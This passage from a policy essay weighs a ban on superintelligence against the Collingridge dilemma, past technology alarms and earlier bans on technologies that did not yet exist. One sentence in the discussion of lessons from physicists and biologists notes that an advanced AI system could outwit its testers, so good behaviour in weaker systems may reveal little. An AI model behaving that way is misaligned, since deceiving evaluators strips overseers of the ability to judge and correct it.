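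None of this gives a date for superintelligence. If, for illustration, it would need 10^30 operations with today's methods, then at the threefold annual rate 10^24 would be enough after 12.6 years. The more compute superintelligence would need today, the longer a government can wait before it has to lower its limits to 10^24.

### Early rules that last too long

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also starts from how little we know but reaches the opposite conclusion. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, he gave superintelligence an 80–90% chance of arriving within twenty years. But he objects to big early rules because nobody yet knows what form the technology and its industry will take, so the rules will probably address the wrong problem.

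Ball told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape which companies and institutions survive, and later lawmakers have to work with what is left. His example is open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He worries more about AI companies growing too powerful than about rogue machines, and he thinks open-source models might be an important counterweight to an AI company worth $50 trillion. A strict safety law could eliminate those models before anyone knew they were needed. Ball admits that they might instead turn out to be terrible, and he sees that uncertainty as another reason to wait.

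He is willing to take small steps and to change his mind. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest models. In 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, because the new "reasoning" models had impressed him. Here waiting for evidence worked as its defenders say it should, and it took only a year. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. A worldwide limit on chips would take much longer to negotiate, so a government that waited for equally good evidence before starting could easily be too late.

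Ball also expects compute thresholds to become outdated, and the calculation above supports him. He would regulate AI companies as a whole instead of individual models. That would work while only a few large companies can build frontier models, but if the compute needed keeps falling, smaller groups that the law doesn't cover could eventually build them too. Ball accepts that some determined wrongdoers will evade the rules, because making sure that none do would require "massive government intrusion into private life". Scher and colleagues fear much the same intrusion, and they want early limits so that governments never have to choose between it and catastrophe.

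Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours letting people innovate without asking permission, stresses that technology changes faster than legislation, which lawyers call the pacing problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, for instance, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add such rules before the Act passed in 2024. Thierer concludes that governments should rely less on detailed statutes written in advance and more on flexible standards, industry codes and courts that compensate people after they suffer harm.

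His premise is hard to dispute, but supporters of a ban can also use it to argue for starting sooner. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and a law takes three years to pass, that compute will have fallen 27-fold by the time the law takes effect. Compensation after the fact suits most of the harms that AI products do now, but not the extinction that ControlAI and MIRI warn of, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

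Ball disagrees with Scher and colleagues mainly about which mistakes would last. Ball expects bad laws to persist and most AI problems to become apparent in time for people to respond. Scher and colleagues think the first serious failure of a superintelligence could be final, while leaders who had agreed to a long halt could still shorten it. Ball can point to many laws that outlived their purpose. Because no superintelligence has existed, Scher and colleagues have to rely on theory and on the behaviour of much weaker systems.

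### Is the dilemma too simple?

Kiran argued in 2012 that Collingridge divides a technology's life too neatly into an early and a late stage. According to Genus and Stirling, Kiran wanted more attention to the middle, when developers and users are still working out what a technology is for. Genus and Stirling themselves object that Collingridge never explains who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain real influence over it. They also think the small steps he favors fit badly with problems that need large and urgent changes, such as climate change. Superintelligence would be another such problem if it is only a few years away.

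In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson tests the dilemma against forty years of experience. He agrees that knowledge and control are in tension, but finds that each varies widely from case to case. A new technology may do harm in familiar ways, since "disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". For example, a government that already understands the harm soot does can regulate a new engine early.

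Parson's most striking counterexample is nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of the dilemma. Engineers could not calculate the risks of a meltdown well, but control was still strong. There were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and almost everybody accepted the need for strict rules, so designers built in several layers of protection. Parson counts the result as a success because only one civilian plant, Chernobyl, had a locally catastrophic failure, though he concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge such rare disasters.

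Parson is less hopeful about AI, which he lists among "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities. Laws that target the name often fail to stop the intended activities, and he notes that researchers easily got round clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. He recommends acting earlier even though this problem would seem to favour waiting. He would restrict research, if necessary, before anyone knows exactly which controls are best, but regulators must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as they learn. He offers this as a middle way between ineffective regulation and broad prohibition, so neither Ball nor Scher's team could accept all of it.

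Croy argues that the remedy is incomplete because keeping a technology correctable costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee what cars would do to the air, they couldn't have known how much to spend on monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy's point also applies to a ban that supporters present as insurance, because they can't show that it is worthwhile without some estimate of how likely and how bad the danger is.

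Croy adds that people know more about some new technologies than others. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than they could predict the car's effects in 1908. Superintelligence is somewhere in between. Nobody has seen one, but researchers have years of experience with the language models that companies hope to develop into one.

### Is it still early?

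Several features make AI easier to control now than it may be later. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. Parson credits similar conditions for the safety of nuclear power, but they include the large scale and heavy capital costs that Collingridge distrusted. Both can be right, because a huge data centre is easy to find but expensive to close.

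Shen, a law professor in Shanghai, argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that other features of AI worsen the dilemma: it develops quickly, works in ways that people can't inspect, spreads across every sector and can cause one failure after another. Shen also describes a political version, in which states that see AI as a contest restrict each other's trade and technology in the name of security, judge risks by strategic advantage, and learn less from one another's rules. An agreement between the United States and China may therefore become harder to reach over time, even if inspecting chips doesn't become harder.

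Language models are past the early stage, since offices, schools and governments already use them every day. A ban on superintelligence alone would still be early in the sense that matters most to Collingridge, because nobody depends on a product that doesn't exist. But the expectation of superintelligence has already created powerful interests. Meta has a division named after it, and President Trump says that whoever wins it wins. Collingridge noticed that competition can make everyone focus on reaching one imagined future faster, so that nobody looks for alternatives.

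Political support for control can also grow with time. Parson observes that campaigners for environmental rules often lose the first round or two, then win as the harm becomes more visible and engineers show that they can reduce it. Something similar may be happening with AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A year later, the hacking incidents had helped to produce a bill in Congress. Waiting may therefore increase support for a ban while making the ban harder to enforce.

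Governments can reduce that second problem before deciding whether to prohibit anything. A register of large chip purchases, like the one ControlAI's draft would require from suppliers, keeps a record of where the chips are, which is difficult to reconstruct later. If superintelligence proves to be distant or impossible, a government would lose little by abolishing the register.

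## What became of past alarms about speculative technologies?

People who call superintelligence science fiction can point to earlier technologies that frightened the public and then did no great harm. A false alarm is a warning that leads to restriction or fear when the danger isn't real. Whether the earlier warnings were false alarms depends on why no great harm followed, and the reasons vary considerably.

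### Two disasters that physicists ruled out

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that air that hot would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so any reaction would die out. They did the main calculation before the first bomb test in 1945, though the surviving report dates from 1946.

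In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the legal scholar Johnson (2016) writes that the scientists "wagered" that the air would not ignite. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) says that their analysis fairly definitively refuted the possibility, although their report recommended further work. Kent is more troubled by Arthur Compton, a project leader, who reportedly said in a published interview that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

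So the scientists took the danger seriously, and they could check and dismiss it before they acted because they understood the relevant physics well. But in 1954, weapons designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add little to a hydrogen bomb's yield. The bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

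Fears about particle colliders, which smash atoms or parts of atoms together at nearly the speed of light, began almost by accident. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a reader of Scientific American asked in 1999 whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned "strangelets", hypothetical specks of an unfamiliar kind of matter. In theory, a strangelet could convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter and shrink the Earth to a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but newspapers were already interested.

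The laboratory asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. The revised version, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four things that would all have to be true for strange matter to cause a disaster: it is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make them, and they carry a negative charge. Experts thought each unlikely. The report also cites evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space, which have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying the Moon.

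The same method applies to another fear, that a collision might tip empty space into a different state and destroy the universe. About 10^47 comparable collisions have happened close enough that we would have felt the effects, and RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10^11. Dividing the second number by the first puts the risk below 2 × 10^−36.

The limits on strangelets were much weaker, and physicists misdescribed them. A team at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, calculated that the chance of rapid disaster in ten years of running was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". As Kent points out, this does not follow. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, so a risk at the limit would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth at some point. The first version of the Brookhaven laboratory's report said that a limit of roughly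 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the revised version gave a recalculated limit of 1 in 100,000 and no longer said whether it was acceptable. With six billion people alive, even the new limit allowed for an expected 60,000 deaths.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero. Jaffe and colleagues argue from theory, and reasonably say that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. But ordinary scientific standards are too loose for judging such risks. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* observes that researchers normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when global catastrophe is at stake.

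No authority restricted the collider experiments. RHIC started in 2000, lawsuits failed to stop CERN's larger collider in 2008, and neither collider has harmed the planet. The physicists were almost certainly right that the experiments were safe, although some of the calculations used to reassure the public were wrong.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

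Joining DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA soon became much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The group had a plausible account of how such bacteria might make people ill, but no evidence that they had done so. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

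About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. These precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outdoors. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

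An NIH team then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, showed that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own, if it was infectious at all. NIH relaxed its rules that year and again in the early 1980s, by which time most experiments were exempt. By the end of 1982, diabetics were using human insulin made by modified bacteria.

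The rules did make some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team hoping to isolate the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, while Genentech avoided the strictest requirements by using synthetic DNA. The scientists of 1974 overestimated the risk of ordinary experiments, but they were right that some combinations of genes would be dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single immune-system gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

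### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become nearly 69 billion in ten hours. If assemblers escaped and fed on living things, they might reduce all life to "grey goo".

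Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* reports an estimate that the machines could convert all life on Earth in three or four hours. At Drexler's speed, a single machine would have become only about 20,000 in that time, too few to see, so the estimate must assume faster copying or a large starting swarm. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas added a physical limit, the heat the machines would give off. He calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C would take about 20 months, and that a faster one would run hotter and be easier to detect.

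The evidence for grey goo consisted of theory and the example of bacteria, which copy themselves. On that evidence, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, urged scientists in a 2000 Wired essay to give up some lines of research altogether. In 2003, when Prince Charles took an interest, the science journalist Highfield asked, "Why all the fuss now", since Drexler had raised the problem in 1986.

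The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology's commercial products. *When small is not always beautiful*, an August 2004 editorial from Fiocruz, reports that campaigners wanted a global moratorium because of possible damage to human cells and tissues. The group's case did not depend on "grey goo", the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines spread out of control.

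British scientists separated the two fears about nanotechnology. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants in a workshop thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, while some wanted more research on the hazards of nanoparticles. In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published the full report, which recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals, with safety tests and labels. It also recommended a ban on releasing free nanoparticles into the environment for purposes such as cleaning polluted soil. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) overstated this as a ban on producing them until people knew more.

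By then, Drexler no longer thought that anyone would need to build runaway replicators, though he still believed that the laws of physics allowed them. With Chris Phoenix, he argued that factories could make things atom by atom without machines that copy themselves. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complains that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues.

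No government restricted replicators, and the scare did not stop funding for the wider field from growing. According to a column in The Independent, worldwide government funding of nanoscience rose from $500 million in 1997 to $3.5 billion in 2004. Very little of this paid for work on assemblers, which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, considered impossible. The smaller worry, about the safety of nanoparticles, lasted longer. In 2022 the European Union banned the white food colouring titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoparticles, because its food-safety agency could no longer rule out damage to DNA.

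### The model OpenAI held back

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. Its evidence was mainly the quality of the model's writing, such as a fluent news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI said it wasn't sure this was the right decision. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity and of making its claims impossible to check.

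OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full-sized model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 itself proved fairly harmless, but OpenAI had correctly foreseen how people would misuse such models. In 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience. The staged release had few drawbacks and ended before anyone could learn whether it had helped. The copy from Brown suggests that a single company could not have held back the technology much longer.

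### When nothing happens

An alarm about a technology can come to nothing because the danger was impossible, because it was real but smaller than people feared, because caution averted it, or because nobody built the technology.

| Alarm | Restraint | Did people later do what others had feared? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | a calculation before the test | yes, in hundreds of open-air explosions | impossible |
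| Colliders | none | yes, since 2000 | impossible, as far as physics can tell |
| Recombinant DNA | seven-month pause, then rules | yes, routinely | smaller danger, perhaps partly averted |
| Grey goo | none on replicators | no | never built |
| GPT-2 | nine-month staged release | yes | smaller danger |

If people go ahead despite a warning and no disaster follows, the warning was probably exaggerated. It is harder to tell whether caution worked, because a danger that never existed would also have caused no disaster. That requires a comparison with people who took less care. Before 2000, for example, governments and companies spent enormous sums fixing computers that might misread the new year. Very little failed, but countries that had spent far less also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted.

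Biologists have worked with recombinant DNA under much looser rules since the early 1980s without causing an epidemic, so most of the original precautions were probably unnecessary. This is less certain for the first few years, when nobody had tested the bacteria, and the record does not cover experiments that are still restricted.

Neither side can use grey goo as a comparison. Calling it a false alarm assumes that assemblers would have been harmless or impossible, which nobody has demonstrated. Supporters of precaution can't claim it as a success either, because no restriction prevented anything.

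### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most systematic attempt to count regulatory false alarms is by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They collected 88 cases that other writers, many of them critics of regulation, had described as overreactions. To qualify as a genuine false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions:

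- A public authority suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Only four cases qualified as false alarms. The chapter lists 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 cases no authority had regulated anything, in seven the critics had ignored another risk from the same source, and in six reducing one risk would have increased another.

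Two of the four genuine false alarms did not involve restricting a product. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a plant disease was as severe as it had been the year before, but it was not. In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base, but no epidemic followed. Health officials stopped the programme after 40 million vaccinations, by which time they had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

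The other two are closer to a ban. American regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. They also withdrew permission to irradiate bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve irradiation for other foods. Reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner think the harm was limited because kitchens and factories had other ways to keep food clean.

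They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their count depends heavily on their definitions. Parents' fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it reduced vaccination in Britain. It is not among the four because health agencies never restricted the vaccine, a criterion that is fair for judging regulators but poor for judging alarms.

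Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published this analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The statistician Louis Anthony Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that its criteria can label a risk "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value. The list gives his objection some support, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although American regulators regard it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that false alarms would remain few.

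The false-alarm rate depends on how the cases are counted. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is under 5%, but four out of the 32 cases that ended in a plain verdict of real or false is 12.5%. If every undecided case proved harmless, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%. None of these rates measures the share of all precautionary rules that prove needless, because the sample contains only rules and scares that somebody had already complained about. None of the 88 cases concerns a technology that nobody had yet built.

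### What base rate?

Knowing how often warnings of catastrophe from unbuilt technologies come true would help in judging the warnings about superintelligence, but nobody has a fair sample from which to calculate this. Critics of a ban tend to cite grey goo and GPT-2, while supporters tend to cite leaded petrol and asbestos. Leaded petrol and asbestos did great harm, but they were ordinary products already on sale when the evidence against them accumulated.

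None of the five alarms in the table was followed by a catastrophe, but five cases are weak evidence. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next case at 1 in 7, and it would still be 1 in 100 after 98 harmless cases. The rule treats all cases as alike, whatever their physics, so its estimate is far too high for colliders and may be too high or too low for AI. Any such record also leaves out catastrophes that kill everyone, because no one would survive to record them.

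AI differs most clearly from grey goo, because hardly anyone tried to build an assembler, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. Superintelligence is therefore less likely to go unbuilt. But well-funded projects can still fail. Japan spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on "fifth-generation" computers that were meant to reason and converse, and they fell well short. Heavy spending is also not evidence that the result would be dangerous. CERN's collider cost at least $10 billion in equipment alone, according to *The Black Hole Case*.

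Heavy investment does affect who can judge the danger impartially. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who followed the RHIC debate, found most of the colleagues he consulted more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Johnson notes that American agencies often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, yet the Department of Energy was free to judge the risk of its own collider. AI companies likewise do most of the testing of their own models. Unlike the physicists, they often warn about what they are building, but critics since GPT-2 have tended to call these warnings advertising.

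The physicists also had evidence that AI researchers lack. They could calculate how hot air loses energy, and they could point to billions of years of cosmic rays that had caused no disaster. No established theory predicts what a much more capable AI system would do, and there is no natural record of superintelligence to check. AI researchers could more easily copy the biologists, who paused the riskiest work, tested weakened bacteria in containment, and relaxed the rules as results came in. Weakened bacteria were a reasonable guide to ordinary ones, but a weak AI system's good behavior may reveal little about how a system that can outwit its testers would behave.

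## Have technologies been banned before they existed?

Governments have several times prohibited weapons and medical procedures that nobody could yet build or perform, so a technology can be banned before it exists. It is harder to judge whether such bans work. Some have lasted for decades and others lapsed once the technology became useful, but a ban can also last simply because nobody wants what it forbids.

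### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 the states at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or "by other new methods" of a similar kind, for five years. Nobody could yet steer a balloon well enough to hit a target, though Austria had tried to bomb Venice from unmanned ones in 1849, and the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier of the United States persuaded the conference to make it temporary, arguing that airships might one day strike decisive points accurately and so shorten wars.

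States gave up nothing by accepting the ban, and it held for its five years, because aerial bombing was then useless. When the conference met again in 1907, airships were flying well, and Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Russia declined to sign a renewal. In November 1911 an Italian pilot threw small bombs from his aeroplane at Ottoman positions near Tripoli. Within a few years both sides in the First World War were bombing cities.

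### Orbit, weather and lasers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space. No state had done so, but both superpowers had satellites and hydrogen bombs, and in 1962 the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. They gave up little by agreeing to the ban, since a missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than a bomb in orbit.

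The Soviet Union came close to breaking the rule when it deployed a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before circling the Earth once, but the American government accepted that this was not a breach. As far as is publicly known, no state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing one to destroy satellites, which Russia denied.

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 forbids its members to attack one another by manipulating natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators had in mind earthquakes, tsunamis and redirected hurricanes, which no army could produce. The nearest real technique was cloud seeding. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States flew about 2,600 missions to prolong the rains over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route, but never established that they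 made much difference. The convention does not prohibit peaceful cloud seeding. Nobody has shown that a state broke the convention, but this is weak evidence that the ban works, because armies still cannot produce the disasters the negotiators had in mind.

Blinding lasers were much closer to use. By 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes at two or three kilometres, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons. In October 1995 states adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which forbids using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not forbid developing or owning them. The US Army cancelled its project the same month. Armies kept lasers that measure distances, guide bombs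 or dazzle people temporarily. Nobody has documented the use of a blinding laser weapon in battle since.

Campaigners often cite Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, in support of a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In a 2015 article for Lawfare, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called it a poor precedent. She argued that weapons bans tend to succeed when the weapon has little unique military value, other weapons can do its job, armies don't yet rely on it, and the rule is narrow and clear. The laser ban had all these advantages, but a ban on autonomous weapons would have few of them, because states already use some of these weapons, expect a great deal from better ones, and can't agree on a definition. If she is right, a ban on a more useful technology could still succeed, but the success of the laser ban is little reason to expect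 it.

### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Nobody could clone a person then, and hardly anyone except a few doctors and a religious sect wanted to. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened for signature a treaty against human cloning, and in 2001 Britain made such cloning a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

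A worldwide treaty against human reproductive cloning failed because states disagreed over whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned child, even though Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Distaste for the idea and the high risk of miscarriage and deformity seem to be much of the reason.

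The Council of Europe acted even further ahead of the technology on gene editing. Its Oviedo Convention, also from 1997, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. CRISPR, the tool that made precise editing cheap, came fifteen years later.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. China had not joined the convention, but its health ministry had prohibited the procedure in 2003. His team forged an ethics approval, and he went to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

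The prohibition did not stop He Jiankui, and his breach became public only when a journalist found his trial documents and he published his own videos. But other scientists condemned him, and nobody is known to have copied him. Demand for embryo editing is low, partly because most couples who might pass on a serious inherited disease can screen their embryos instead, though it may be growing. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

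### Mirror life

The closest parallel to superintelligence is the mirror bacterium, an organism that does not exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Natural life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

The World Health Organization (WHO) warns in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise natural molecules, so they might miss it. Most antibiotics would not work on it either.

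Scientists once saw the same property as an advantage. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* notes that George Church and Ed Regis proposed mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a safe place for experiments because it would not interact with the rest of nature. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells, according to *Mirror Life* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators.

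In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the scientists had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun work on a mirror cell and now want such work to stop.

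The scientists thought that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. The Congressional Research Service reports that making a mirror organism within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion over about 13 years. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the ability is 10 to 30 years away.

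Some researchers objected that the warning, like the campaign against superintelligence, was premature. They doubted that it was prudent to call for a moratorium before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it. Kate Adamala answered that the work did not depend on breakthroughs that might never come. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she said, "I can draw you a list of things that need to happen", but nobody can draw up such a list for superintelligence.

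There is less evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Participants in a US National Academies workshop noted that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing and that views varied. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. KZ24 News reports that, according to British scientific advisers, its reversed structure could also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

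### Two years of responses

Official bodies nevertheless took up the subject within weeks. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* records that Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, which concluded that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life existed. In September Germany's commission for biological safety endorsed the scientists' recommendations. According to ECOticias, a Spanish environmental news site, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work.

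Proposals for firmer rules followed. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment recommended a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders to prepare for stronger government action. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. BBC Science Focus dates the paper to March 2026.

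RAND went further in a strategy summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. It rejects the usual advice to start with light rules and adjust them, because there may be few early warnings and the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. It also calls for the United States to work with China from the start, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race. MIRI's researchers make nearly the same two arguments about superintelligence.

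The United States Government took the most concrete step on 20 July 2026 with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy prohibits federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. According to a footnote, these experiments include creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. But according to another footnote, only a new statute could stop the research nationwide, so a company that takes no federal money could still attempt it. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules.

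CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories will impede work on infectious diseases. The society is objecting to the policy in general, not to the footnote on mirror organisms. The Chinese site Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet.

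How early in the process a ban should apply is unsettled. Mirror molecules can make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and WHO does not consider them a focus of concern. Some scientists would start the ban at the mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell. Banning only the finished organism would let laboratories complete almost every step towards it, but banning the ribosome might slow production of useful molecules. Supporters of limits on the precursors of superintelligence face the same choice, except that hundreds of millions of people already use AI.

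According to WHO, a ban on mirror bacteria themselves would sacrifice few benefits. Their main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules in bulk, and chemists may be able to make enough without them. Former members of a US biosecurity board suggest in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that before a dangerous experiment, researchers should ask whether it addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat. Making a mirror bacterium seems unlikely to pass that test.

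So far, scientists' own restraint has mattered more than law. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning believe nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. An article in Think Global Health argues that restraint isn't enough, because once the technology is feasible, nobody could easily stop a determined person from using it.

### The record

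| Technology and date of rule | How close it was | Who wanted it | What the rule forbade | Cost | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air, 1899 | balloons, but no way to aim | few armies at first, later most | dropping explosives, for five years | none | until bombing became useful |
| Mass-destruction weapons in orbit, 1967 | superpowers had the parts | some military planners | placing them in orbit or elsewhere in space | small, given missiles | yes, as far as is known |
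| Hostile weather modification, 1977 | cloud seeding only | the US in Vietnam | hostile use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | small | yes, with little temptation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | prototypes, one on sale | the US Army, a Chinese arms company | use and transfer | cancelled projects | no documented use in battle |
| Heritable gene editing, 1997 | no precise tool | hardly anyone, later a few scientists and start-ups | changing descendants' genomes | perhaps some preventable disease | known breach in 2018 |
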